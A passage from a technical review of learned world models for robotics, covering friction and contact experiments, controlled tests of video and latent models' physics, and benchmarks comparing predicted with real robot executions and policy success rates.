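The 2021 claim is therefore too strong if it means that deep networks can't learn stiff contact. The real cube is stiffer than even the hard die, and Allen and colleagues' network learned its motion from at most 16 trajectories. But stiff contact does greatly increase the data an ordinary network needs if it receives only an object's position, orientation and velocity. The increase is much smaller if the network represents the separate points of contact and receives the distances between surfaces. A robot with only a camera has to estimate those distances.

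### The same push 2,000 times

Friction also raises the question of whether outcomes that look random really are. At MIT, a robot arm with a thin rod pushed a steel block 15 cm at 2 cm per second, always at the same place on the block and in the same direction relative to it. It repeated the push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces: plywood, polyurethane and the hard plastics ABS and Delrin. The block's paths varied widely, and on some surfaces they formed separate clusters.

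*A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) treated such variation as noise. It also reported 100 repeats of each of several hundred shorter pushes. Some pushes brought the block to nearly the same place every time, others left it in scattered places, and a few had two or more typical outcomes. The standard deviation was between 10% and 40% of the expected movement. The paper's model predicted the average result and its spread from the point of contact, the push's speed and its angle relative to the block. Its squared error was about half that of a standard formula, and the model stopped improving after fewer than 1,000 examples.

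That model's inputs didn't include the angle at which the block lay on the surface. This angle varied over the series of 2,000 pushes because the robot dragged the block back after each push by an off-center ring, which turned the block. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) therefore plotted the paths relative to the surface instead of the block. Paths that began at different angles curved in different directions and rarely crossed, which suggests that the starting angle largely determines the outcome.

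An angle can matter this much if friction depends on the direction of sliding. This may happen on wood, where fibers form tiny asymmetric ridges. The values that Ma and Rodriguez fitted for plywood imply a friction coefficient of about 0.29 in one direction and 0.22 in the opposite direction. When they simulated 500 pushes with ordinary friction, all the paths coincided relative to the block. With direction-dependent friction, the paths spread out much as the real ones had.

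They then predicted the result of each real push from the starting angle alone. The table shows the original spread (standard deviation) and the remaining error. Position is measured along the axis on which the block moved furthest.

| Surface | Position: spread | Position: remaining error | Rotation: spread | Rotation: remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm | 4.7° | 2.1° |
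| Polyurethane | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 4.5° | 1.1° |
| ABS | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Delrin | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 1.3° | 1.3° |

The starting angle explains 98% of the variance in position on polyurethane, 84% on plywood, 75% on Delrin and 63% on ABS. It also explains most of the variance in rotation on plywood and polyurethane, but very little on the hard plastics, Delrin and ABS.

How the robot collected its data partly explains the difference. On ABS, the cycle of pushing and dragging returned the block to nearly the same angle for about 150 pushes, then to a second angle for all the rest. Delrin behaved similarly. The starting angle therefore varied too little to explain much of the scatter, while hundreds of pushes over the same path wore down the surface and changed its friction. Ma and Rodriguez attribute most of the remaining scatter on these plastics to wear.

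### Randomness and missing state

A robot that can't observe the block's angle can reasonably treat the spread as noise. Its model then averages over the angles in its training data, much as a language model averages over possible writers. But the mix of angles here came from how the robot dragged the block back. If another robot starts its pushes from different angles, the model's average and its estimate of the noise can both be wrong, even with the same block and surface. Adding the starting angle to the model's input would remove most of the apparent noise on plywood and polyurethane.

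Wear is harder to include, since its effect depends on everything that has slid over each part of the surface. A cube balanced on its edge is hard to predict for a different reason. The robot already measures the cube's tilt, but not precisely enough to tell which way it will fall, and even a much more precise measurement would let a model predict only slightly further ahead. The model therefore has to allow for the cube falling either way, even if the physics is deterministic.

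### From a cube to a whole robot

Small experiments are good for identifying causes. Parmar and colleagues could change stiffness while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real hand and a crate of fruit. Such experiments are less informative about how hard the whole task is. The die has no motors and touches only a flat floor, and the real cube had printed markers on every side so that cameras could track it precisely.

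A robot hand may have ten possible points of contact with an object, and at each one the surfaces can be apart, sticking or slipping. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, although the object's shape rules out many of them. An ordinary network's training data is unlikely to include enough examples of each combination for the network to learn it separately.

Some evidence suggests that learned contact models can work for whole robots. Xu and colleagues trained their learned model, NeRD, separately on each of several simulated robots, using 100,000 random trajectories per robot. For a four-legged walking robot, policies trained entirely inside the learned model earned almost exactly the same reward in the original simulator. For a smaller four-legged robot that had to spin, the learned model overestimated the reward by 17%. These results show that a network can reproduce a simulator's version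 of contact, which may differ from real contact. The researchers also tested a policy on a real arm, which stopped on average 1.9 mm from its targets, but the task was only to reach a point in space.

*Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics* (2024) comes closer to real contact by applying a graph network to a real robot made of three rigid rods held together by cables. The network predicted the robot's motion more accurately than an earlier physics engine did, even though sensors measured only part of the robot's state. Adapting NeRD to a real robot still requires the full state.

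A peach is softer than an acrylic cube, so its impacts should be easier to learn, going by Parmar and colleagues' results. But a model of the peach has to track how far the flesh has deformed and whether it has already bruised, in addition to the position and orientation it would track for a rigid cube. Feedback also helps more with slow pushes than with impacts. A robot can correct a slow push if it sees the peach start to turn, but an impact may be over before the next camera image arrives.

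## Controlled tests of whether video and latent models learn physics

Unlike most of the cube and block models, which started from measured positions, video and latent models start from images or other sensor readings. A realistic prediction is weak evidence that they have learned why things move. A stronger test is to change one physical condition, or show an event that can't happen, and check whether the model's prediction responds as it should.

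### A walker on slippery floors

In their experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, Schäfer and colleagues distinguish kinematic from dynamic predictions of motion. A kinematic prediction continues the existing positions, velocities and accelerations, while a dynamic one accounts for the causes of the motion, such as mass, friction and contact. For example, when a person steps onto ice, a kinematic prediction is that they keep walking.

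The researchers trained DreamerV3, a widely used latent world model, on the walker. For each imagined step they took the body's height and vertical speed and calculated what these would be 25 milliseconds later at constant velocity. Their measure, the imagined kinematic-consistency error, is the average squared departure from that calculation:

iKCE = (1/T) Σ |x̂(t+1) − kin(x̂(t))|²

Here x̂(t) is the imagined height and speed, kin is the constant-velocity extrapolation and T is the number of steps. If the body is at 1.20 m and rising at 0.40 m/s, the extrapolation gives 1.21 m and 0.40 m/s. An imagined next state of 1.21 m and 0.35 m/s adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum. A model that only extrapolated would score zero, so a low score doesn't indicate a good model. The score should change with friction as it does in the simulator that the model imitates.

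Schäfer and colleagues multiplied the normal friction by 13 values from 0.1 to 1.7 and ran 20 rollouts of 64 steps (1.6 seconds) at each. In the simulator, a tenfold drop in friction raised the score by about two thirds. The policy's reward fell below half its normal level when friction fell to a fifth of normal. In the imagined rollouts, the score stayed statistically flat over the whole range, and two more training runs gave the same result. The model did respond to noise added to the joint readings.

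A model trained only at normal friction cannot learn what changing the friction does, so the researchers trained another with a random friction in each episode. Its policy walked well on all the floors, and its imagined rollouts still showed a flat response to friction. But the simulator's response was now only half as steep as before, and the difference between simulator and model was no longer statistically clear.

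The average could also miss an effect of friction. Over 64 steps, the first model scored 0.0026, about 30 times the simulator's 0.000086. Slippery floors raised the simulator's score by roughly 0.00004. The same increase would have raised the model's score by less than 2%, far inside its margin of error of about 23%. The step-by-step record is more convincing. In the simulator, the error spiked sharply when the feet landed, and the timing of the spikes shifted with friction. In the imagined rollouts, a burst of error in the first step or two was followed by a smooth tail that looked nearly the same at three different frictions.

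Schäfer and colleagues point out that they tested only one simulated body and one family of world models. The study is also limited because the models received only five observations before predicting. Even in the simulator, the effect of friction on the score was undetectable over 32 steps and became clear only over 64.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

The best-known evidence that video models don't learn physical laws comes from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million clips of simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. Each model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's velocity, and generated the rest of the clip.

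Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the largest model's velocity error for steady motion was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring the videos. Outside the range, it was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A mid-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

Results were more hopeful for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight object types, which makes 70 combinations, and kept 10 for testing. Human raters judged 67% of the model's videos of the test combinations physically abnormal when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, the rate was 24%.

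Outside its training range, a model seemed to copy the nearest example. One that had seen only fast balls made slow ones speed up. If its training also included mirrored videos, a slow ball sometimes turned around, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. In another test, models learned from videos in which color always went with shape, such as red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests that broke this pairing, the models changed the shape to fit the color, for example by turning a blue ball into a square. Kang and colleagues called this "case-based" generalization and concluded that scaling alone was not enough for models to discover physical laws.

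The models had at most 456 million parameters and were not pretrained on ordinary video. If every ball in a model's training data moves fast, the data fit both Newton's first law and a rule that balls always move fast. A person rejects the second rule because of everything else they have seen move. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from narrow data alone, which may differ from what it would learn after training on millions of ordinary videos.

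### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained video models on a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. They fine-tuned each model on 5,206 rendered videos with the ordinary flow-matching loss and no physics term. Before fine-tuning, none of the models could produce a normal swing.

Small swings of a pendulum all take about the same time, but large ones take longer. If θ is the largest angle in radians and T₀ the period of a small swing, the period is approximately

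T = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

By the exact formula, a 60-degree swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10-degree one. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, but five of the six models reproduced it when given two seconds of a swing to continue. The models slowed the swing by nearly as much when the opening clip showed an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on its size, so copying the clip's period doesn't explain the result.

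Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, most of the six models failed. Two left the lamp hanging motionless at that angle in all 40 attempts. Only Wan, the most accurate of the six, usually got the slowing right. A pendulum's future depends on its velocity as well as its position, and a still image doesn't show velocity. Li and colleagues conclude that a wrong video may come from a wrong estimate of the state, even when the model has learned the law.

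The models also extrapolated beyond the lamps they were trained on, which had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 m. For lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m, the lamps in Wan's videos swung as if their lengths were off by a median of at most 6.3%. A model that copied the nearest training case, as Kang and colleagues' models did, would have been off by at least 14%.

Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained video generator. Both fit the lamp videos about twice as closely as Wan and learned the slowing. But they extrapolated to the new lengths only about half the time, and when a scene contained three lamps, the models merged them into one. Kang and colleagues also trained their generators from scratch, so broad pretraining may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

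Sudden events were harder to predict. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on videos of a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed with each impact. In the model's predictions, the block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. The figure stayed below half even when the model was given true frames before each two-second segment. The compressed frames contained the impacts, so the failure was in the prediction. The networks in the die experiment had a similar weakness with stiff contact, even though they received positions directly.

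Gravity and damping were the same for all the lamps, so the study didn't test whether a model can infer a hidden property that varies, such as the friction under the walker.

### Possible and impossible events

Researchers often treat a latent model's prediction error as a measure of surprise, because the model doesn't produce a video to inspect. If the model has learned that solid objects can't pass through each other, its error should rise when one object passes through another.

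Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) checked this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* with V-JEPA 2, a latent video model of LeCun's JEPA type. They rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at that height or continuing to fall.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
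| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A threshold fitted on separate scenes classified 53.9% of events correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever a sphere came to rest on the solid platform, the threshold flagged the event as impossible. In another set of videos, the error for about 84% of short clips was no higher than for versions that repeated one frame.

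This is strong evidence against using the raw error as a physics detector, but weaker evidence that the model has learned no physics, because the model may hold information that its error doesn't reflect. Hristov and colleagues looked for such information with IntPhys 2, a benchmark of paired possible and impossible events. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the benchmark's designers used controlled videos because appearance or generic motion reveals part of the answer in many physics tests. A simple classifier using V-JEPA 2's internal representation got 57.9% right, and one using that of VideoMAE 2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, got 49.2%. The same kind of classifier identified changes in appearance 98% of the time in V-JEPA 2.

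Older benchmarks give higher figures. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) read the internal states of video generators and separated possible from impossible events with up to 81% accuracy on IntPhys and InfLevel. The same test on the compressed video entering the network gave only 50% accuracy, so the network had made the information accessible. They also recovered a ball's starting velocity from internal states on Kang and colleagues' videos. But the network had processed the whole clip, so the ball's motion was already in its input. A model can represent a ball's speed in a finished video and still predict the next video badly. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

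### Benchmarks for generated video

The main test against real footage is now Physics-IQ Verified, a revision of Physics-IQ. It uses 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A typical model receives one frame and a description of the setup, then generates five seconds of video. Four measures compare the generated video with the real one on where, when and how strongly things move, and on how closely the pixels match. For measures of overlap in motion, the benchmark divides the model's score by the score of the second take of the same experiment, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the motion in the generated video has an overlap of 0.3 with the recorded motion, and the motion in the second take has an overlap of 0.6, the model scores 0.5 on that measure.

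In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear descriptions or irrelevant movement in over half of the 198 test videos in the original Physics-IQ benchmark. Fixing these problems and changing the scoring moved Wan 2.2 from first to third among six models, so older rankings are unreliable.

Scores have risen quickly since that revision appeared in June 2026. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a comparison in July, and *StrucPhysVideo* (Awomo-WM Team, 2026) added another in September. The latest figures are from November, in *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a program chose the best of three videos from the same generator.

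| Model | Score out of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | Shang and colleagues |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | Shang and colleagues |
| MiniMax-H3 | 40.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PhiZero | 41.2 | Shang and colleagues |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 | *StrucPhysVideo* |
| MiniMax-H3, best of three | 44.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 | *StrucPhysVideo* |

Cosmos3-Nano scored 29.1 in one of these comparisons and 33.1 in another, so gaps of a few points mean little. Choosing among three videos raised the score without further training, which shows that MiniMax-H3 was already generating some better continuations. Zhang and colleagues chose them using V-JEPA 2's prediction error minus its error on frozen frames from the same video. Without this subtraction, the score rose only to 42.9.

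The 100-point mark represents a repeat of the experiment, not human performance. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) asked people to predict what would happen next in 20 short scenes. In one scene with a red cube, only 27% predicted the recorded outcome, in which nothing moved, while 40% predicted what the video model Cosmos-3 generated. A model can therefore fail to match the recording and still match what many people expect. But Cosmos-3 did poorly on simple falls, where its objects took a plausible time to fall in 46% of cases. The gravity implied by its videos averaged 8.1 m/s², not far from the true 9.8, but the standard deviation was 11.9.

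Other benchmarks use an AI judge to rate whether a video looks physically right. On the hard part of VideoPhy-2, the judge gave 62.8% of the videos from Zhang and colleagues' best-of-three method at least four out of five for both following the prompt and physical common sense. Such judges are imperfect, and in *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), scores based on an AI's answers about physics had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings. On the same benchmark, four video models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, averaged 0.93 out of 1 for showing the right objects, 0.66 for the right actions and 0.57 for the right physics.

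### Missing structure or missing evidence

One reading of these results is that the models have no representation of causes. Zidan and colleagues conclude that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behavior but don't enforce physical laws. Cui and Ma would therefore build some of the laws in. Their proposed model describes a scene by positions q and momenta p, and learns an energy function H(q, p) that determines the motion:

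dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

With these equations, the energy stays constant whatever function the network learns, because the two contributions to its change cancel. This describes a frictionless pendulum well, but friction and inelastic contact remove energy from the motion, so they need extra terms. A robot squeezing a peach has to deal with friction, contact and a soft object, and Cui and Ma acknowledge that real scenes with these features are a challenge for the approach.

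The other explanation is that the models lack varied training data, or inputs that reveal the relevant condition. The lamp results favor this explanation for smooth motion. Ordinary video models learned a small nonlinear effect without built-in laws, and most of the failures they made when given a single frame disappeared when they were given two seconds of motion. Kang and colleagues also provide partial support, since they found that a greater variety of combinations helped far more than additional videos of the same kind. They argue that real video is harder to cover than language because speeds, viewpoints and positions all vary continuously. They also cite evidence that language models, like video models, sometimes imitate similar examples, in their case when doing arithmetic.

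The model still got the rocking block's impacts wrong when it had the true preceding frames, so missing inputs don't explain the errors. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are too brief to influence training much, whereas the slowing of a large swing acts throughout every cycle. If so, giving impacts more weight during training might help without changing the model's structure.

The walker could provide a cleaner test. Schäfer and colleagues propose giving the model between 5 and 64 observations before each rollout, adding the friction value to its inputs in another version, and using the same fixed actions in the simulator and the model so that the policy can't adapt. The training should include many levels of friction. It would also help to check first that a separate program can work out the friction from the longer recordings, and to compare the predicted positions with the simulator's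 instead of relying on iKCE.

If the longer recordings make the predictions respond correctly, the original model lacked evidence. If only the version that receives the friction value responds, the model can use friction but can't infer it. If neither responds, the fault must lie in the model or its training. Testing frictions outside the training range would show whether a model that responds has learned a rule that extends to new floors or only matches each floor to the most similar one in its training data.

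## Comparisons of predicted and real robot executions

The most direct way to check a robot's world model is to compare its prediction with what a real robot did. In a paired test, researchers record a real run, including every motor command, then give the model only the first camera images and the commands. The model generates a video of the whole run. The video and the recording start from the same scene and follow the same commands, so most differences between them are the model's errors. A few may be due to chance, because the same commands don't always produce the same results.

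### Replaying a robot's commands

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven action-conditioned world models in *WorldOracle*. The four tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring colored water, and opening or closing drawers. In 275 recordings of about two minutes each, people either controlled one of two robots (the AgiBot G2 or YAM) or did the tasks with their own hands. Each recording contains several consecutive attempts, and about 40% of the attempts fail. Another 60 shorter recordings show a policy controlling the AgiBot robot. Five of the models predicted robot runs and three predicted human hands; Nvidia's Cosmos 3 did both.

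In one fruit-picking run, the real gripper closed and missed the fruit. Given the same commands, a model generated a convincing video of the gripper picking up the fruit. Someone using the model to test a policy would count this failure as a success.

Duan and colleagues scored the videos from 0 to 100 on four measures. For physical outcomes, an AI judge wrote short statements about the last real frame of each attempt, such as which fruit was in which basket, and checked whether each was true of the predicted frame. Spatial alignment measures how close the arms and objects stay to their real positions. Local fidelity measures how well the picture matches within the regions that contain the arms and objects, so that the background doesn't dominate the score. For models that also generate wrist-camera views, the researchers checked that the arm was in the right place in every view. When 119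 people compared pairs of predictions, they agreed with the measures 88% to 93% of the time.

The table shows the results for the AgiBot robot under human control. The overall score is the average of outcomes, alignment and local fidelity.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 72.54 | 60.26 |
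| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 53.12 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 53.32 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 51.15 | 38.31 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 55.64 | 42.06 |

The full-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so they understate the decline. If those 30 seconds count for a quarter of the average, Cosmos 3 scored about 17 over the remaining minute and a half, while GE-Sim 2.0 scored about 60. Cosmos 3 was second over 30 seconds and last over the full episode, so a short test would have been a poor guide to how the models rank on long tasks.

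In a replay, errors grow as they do in any rollout, but the commands can also stop matching the model's video. After the model shows a successful grasp that didn't happen, the real robot reaches for the fruit again while the gripper in the video is already holding it.

The outcome score is also based on individual statements about the scene, not on the percentage of attempts that a model predicted correctly. If a scene has four pieces of fruit and the robot moves one, a model that predicts no movement still gets three of the four statements right. An outcome score near 50 is therefore a weaker result than it appears.

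### Right arm, wrong object

The models predicted the arm much better than the object it was handling. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot robot, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm alignment and 29.1 for object alignment, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Duan and colleagues found the same gap in every model, for both robots and for human hands. The commands almost determine where the arm goes, but the object's motion depends on exactly where the fingers touch it, how firmly they hold it and how slippery it is.

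A model can therefore follow the arm closely and still get the outcome wrong. In one drawer run, a prediction scored 80.8 for alignment but zero for the outcome, because it showed a green drawer still open when the real robot had closed it. In a towel run, a prediction got the outcome right, with the gripper holding the yellow towel, but scored only 9.7 for alignment because the arm and towel took a very different path from the real ones.

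Fruit picking was the hardest task for GE-Sim 2.0 and was also hard for the other models. Pouring water went relatively well, although liquids are hard to model. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because a cup is large and easy to grasp, whereas a small fruit requires precise contact. If so, a gap of a few millimeters between finger and fruit can matter more than the complexity of the physics that follows.

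GE-Sim 2.0's lead may come from receiving commands as images, with the gripper's planned pose drawn at the pixels where the gripper should appear. But its developers had also pretrained it on data from an earlier AgiBot robot, and on YAM its lead over the next-best model shrank from 20 points to 7. Over full YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 had the better outcome score, 62.9 to 49.4.

*GigaWorld-1* provides a cleaner comparison because it tests several ways of giving commands to the same base model. On a measure of how closely the predicted arm motion followed the real path, the model scored 0.158 without commands. Supplying the commands as separate inputs raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing them as image maps and stacking these with the video frames raised it to 0.353. The way the model receives commands therefore affects how well it predicts the arm's motion, but the comparison doesn't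 show that better arm motion also corrects the predicted outcomes.

### Policies acting inside a world model

When a world model replays the commands recorded in a real run, the commands contain clues about the outcome. The policy or person who chose them was watching the real scene, so a second reach toward the same object suggests that the first one missed. To replace real tests with a world model, engineers have to run the policy in closed loop, so that it chooses each action from the latest predicted images. This could save labor, since testing OpenVLA, a well-known policy, on real robots took 100 hours of people's time for 2,500 runs.

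WMBench, the benchmark in *GigaWorld-1*, tests world models in this way. It contains 2,989 recordings of eight tasks, about half from people controlling robots and half from different versions of a policy, with both successes and failures. More than 100 teams entered world models in a public competition. From their entries, the researchers took 324,000 short video segments and chained them into complete runs of 20 to 30 segments, which makes somewhere between 11,000 and 16,000 runs. Three people graded each run on this scale:

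| Grade | Outcome | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Matches the real run | Realistic, with the arm and objects in the right places |
| 2 | Matches the real run | Visibly flawed |
| 1 | Wrong | Stable, with the arm mostly following its commands |
| 0 | Wrong | Badly distorted |

People can't grade every new model, so the researchers looked for automatic scores that would give similar results. They calculated how well each score correlated with the human grades across the entries.

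| Automatic score | What it measures | Correlation with human grade |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Whether objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Whether depth, lighting and overlap look right | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Whether the video shows the requested task | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment | Whether descriptions of the real and predicted videos match | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | An AI judge's rating of contact and forces | −0.11 |
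| Photometric consistency | Whether surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | Whether the background stays stable | −0.45 |

Stability scores can mislead because a model can do well on them by generating a still image and ignoring every command. The researchers attribute the poor result for interaction quality to the AI judge, since such judges can't yet reliably assess physical realism.

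The high correlations also call for some caution, because the human grade depends on appearance as well as on the correct outcome. A clean video of the wrong outcome gets a higher grade than a distorted video of the wrong outcome. Scores for visual quality would therefore correlate with the grade even if they were unrelated to outcomes. A correlation with outcomes alone would be more useful to someone testing policies.

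The same caution applies to the headline result for GigaWorld-1, the model the researchers built from these findings. Its average across six automatic scores, including semantic alignment, was 14.9% higher than that of the best general-purpose video model. A comparison of success rates on four real tasks is more relevant. GigaWorld-1's predictions followed the real rates more closely than those of three models from the competition, which often overestimated how well the policy would do.

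After 32 to 40 seconds, a base model with memory of earlier frames, including the first one, had about 60% less squared error per pixel than the same model without that memory.

### Turning generated video into robot actions

Some robots may instead use a video model that takes an image and an instruction and generates a video of the task being done. A second program then works out the movements that would produce the video. This program is often an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the action between successive frames. If the video shows something physically impossible, the movements should fail when a robot tries them.

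In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026), Fan, Chi and colleagues had a real robot carry out movements from videos generated by eight models on nine tasks. Hailuo, a commercial model, had the best overall score on their benchmark of video quality, understanding, physics and planning, but only 2.5% of its videos led to success on the robot. Three other models never succeeded. A model that Fan and colleagues' own group had trained on robot data had the highest success rate, 40.7%, equivalent to 33 successes in 81 attempts.

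The inverse dynamics model may have caused some of these failures, since it was trained only on real recordings and could misread an oddly drawn arm. *RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested its own program for this step on real videos of successful runs. When a simulated robot carried out the movements the program extracted, 95.7% of the runs succeeded again. For videos of human hands, which need a different program, the figure was 97.1%. The tests used simulated copies of real scenes so that other laboratories could repeat them, and runs that succeeded or failed in the real scenes had the same outcomes in the copies.

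Generated videos did much worse, especially when they showed a robot. The best general-purpose model, Wan 2.6, had an average success rate of 77% over eight tasks when it generated human hands and 22.5% over eight partly different tasks when it generated a robot arm. For putting an object on a plate, which was in both sets, the rates were 70% and 20%. Each task had only about ten runs, so the individual rates are rough, but the gap is large. In one failure, an object in the video rose when the fingers had only touched it.

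Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, which contain far more human hands than robot arms. They also observed that robot arms in the videos often bent or stretched, while hands kept their shape. Training Cosmos further on just 50 recordings per task raised its average with a robot arm from 5% to 47.5%, but the improved model still often got the positions of objects wrong and missed them.

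### Success rates that match reality

The results are much better when the goal is to find out which policy works best. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made this their explicit goal in *WorldEval*, rather than trying to reproduce each real run. They ran four policies in a world model, had an AI system judge the videos and compared the success rates with those of real robots. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation r, which is 1 if the predicted rates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones.

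*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model for each task on about 600 short recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. It then ran several versions of four kinds of policy in closed loop inside these models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six general-purpose policies from a public ranking by replaying their commands.

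| Study | Policies | Real tests | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 40 runs per task | 0.96, 0.89 and 0.98 on three tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Several versions of 4 kinds | 20 starting layouts per task | From 0.85 to 0.99 on four tasks |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 sessions for each policy | 0.98 |

On Li and colleagues' three tasks, the world model had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.41 for a conventional simulator with a copy of the real scene. The world model was also more convenient, because such a simulator takes considerable work to build for each new scene.

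Some of these correlations are more convincing than others. With only four policies, r has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so one of Li and colleagues' three results is not significant. High correlations are also easier to get when some policies are obviously better than others. The result with six policies and 540 runs is stronger, although the replayed commands may have revealed some outcomes. Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by running the policies in closed loop, but they took their starting layouts from the same range as the training data.

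Another weakness of WorldEval is that its world model receives signals from inside the policy's own network instead of motor commands. The world model could in principle learn to recognize signals from a weak policy and generate failures without modeling what the movements would do.

Companies also use this approach. In June 2025, 1X, which makes humanoid robots, reported on a world model that generates video and estimates whether the task will succeed. The company uses it to choose between checkpoints, the versions of a policy saved during training. In blind tests on a real robot, checkpoints with clearly higher predicted scores tended to do better, though 1X gave no correlation coefficient. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that Google DeepMind built on its Veo video generator. According to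 Wang and colleagues, the system's tests include both ordinary and unfamiliar situations.

Wang and colleagues also used their world model to produce training data. A person controlled a robot inside the model in real time, and policies learned from 100 of these demonstrations per task. Diffusion policies trained this way averaged 87.9% of the maximum score, compared with 90.3% after training on real demonstrations. The gap was larger for another kind of policy, π0.5, which averaged 73.1% compared with 88.8%. The tasks involved ropes and piles of small objects as well as rigid objects, and the world models stayed stable for more than ten minutes. Each model can train in less than a day on one processor, but it covers only one task, and the researchers restricted how the robot could move in some of the tasks.

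### How wrong predictions can give the right ranking

A world model can mispredict many runs and still rank policies correctly, because ranking depends only on averages. Suppose that a policy really succeeds with probability p. The model shows a success in a fraction a of the runs that really succeed, and in a fraction b of those that really fail. The predicted success rate is then

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

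If a and b are the same for every policy and a is larger than b, the predicted rate rises in a straight line with the real one. As the number of runs grows, r approaches 1 even if the model is wrong about a large share of them.

1X calculates that a model with 70% accuracy on individual outcomes can pick the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. If the real rates are 60% and 45%, and the model is right 70% of the time about both successes and failures, the predicted rates are 54% and 48%, a difference of only 6 points. Identifying the better checkpoint 90% of the time then requires about 230 imagined runs of each, compared with about 36 real runs of each, but imagined runs are much easier to repeat.

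Ranking policies by their predicted success rates can fail when the model's error rates differ between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 45%, and the model correctly predicts every success. When A fails, it misses by a wide margin, and the model predicts success for only 10% of those failures. B usually misses narrowly, and the model predicts success for half of its failures. The predicted success rates are then 64% for A and 73% for B, so the worse policy ranks higher.

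*WorldFailBench* (2026) argues that matching real success rates doesn't show that a model reproduces how policies fail. It compares predicted and real executions by the kinds of mistakes, when they happen during the task, and the conditions under which success turns into failure. Engineers need this information to fix a policy. If a model predicts a successful grasp every time the real gripper narrowly misses, it won't help them discover that the gripper closes too early.

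### Why world models expect success

Most robot recordings are demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot and usually succeeds. In demonstrations of picking up fruit, the fruit nearly always rises after the gripper closes near it. A model can fit this data well by learning that closing the gripper lifts the fruit, without learning how close the fingers have to be to the fruit. Only recordings in which the gripper misses can correct this.

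The mix of outcomes in the training data matters even if the data include every kind of miss. Suppose the camera image doesn't show whether the fingers have a firm hold, and the robot lifts the fruit in 95% of such scenes in the training data. The model minimizes its loss by predicting a successful lift 95% of the time. If a new policy gets a firm hold in only half of those scenes, the prediction is still 95%. In the formula, b is close to a for these scenes, so the model's predictions barely distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

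1X observed this bias in its own model. When the training data contained no failures, objects in the model's videos shifted into easier positions, and grippers grasped things that were out of reach. Adding failures that happened while a policy was controlling the robot helped most. Failures that people staged helped less, because they were too obvious and didn't resemble the mistakes that policies make.

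*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the bias against a conventional simulator instead of a real robot, using four policies on three two-armed tasks. For the original world model, the best-fitting line was

predicted rate = 0.087 + 0.919 × actual rate

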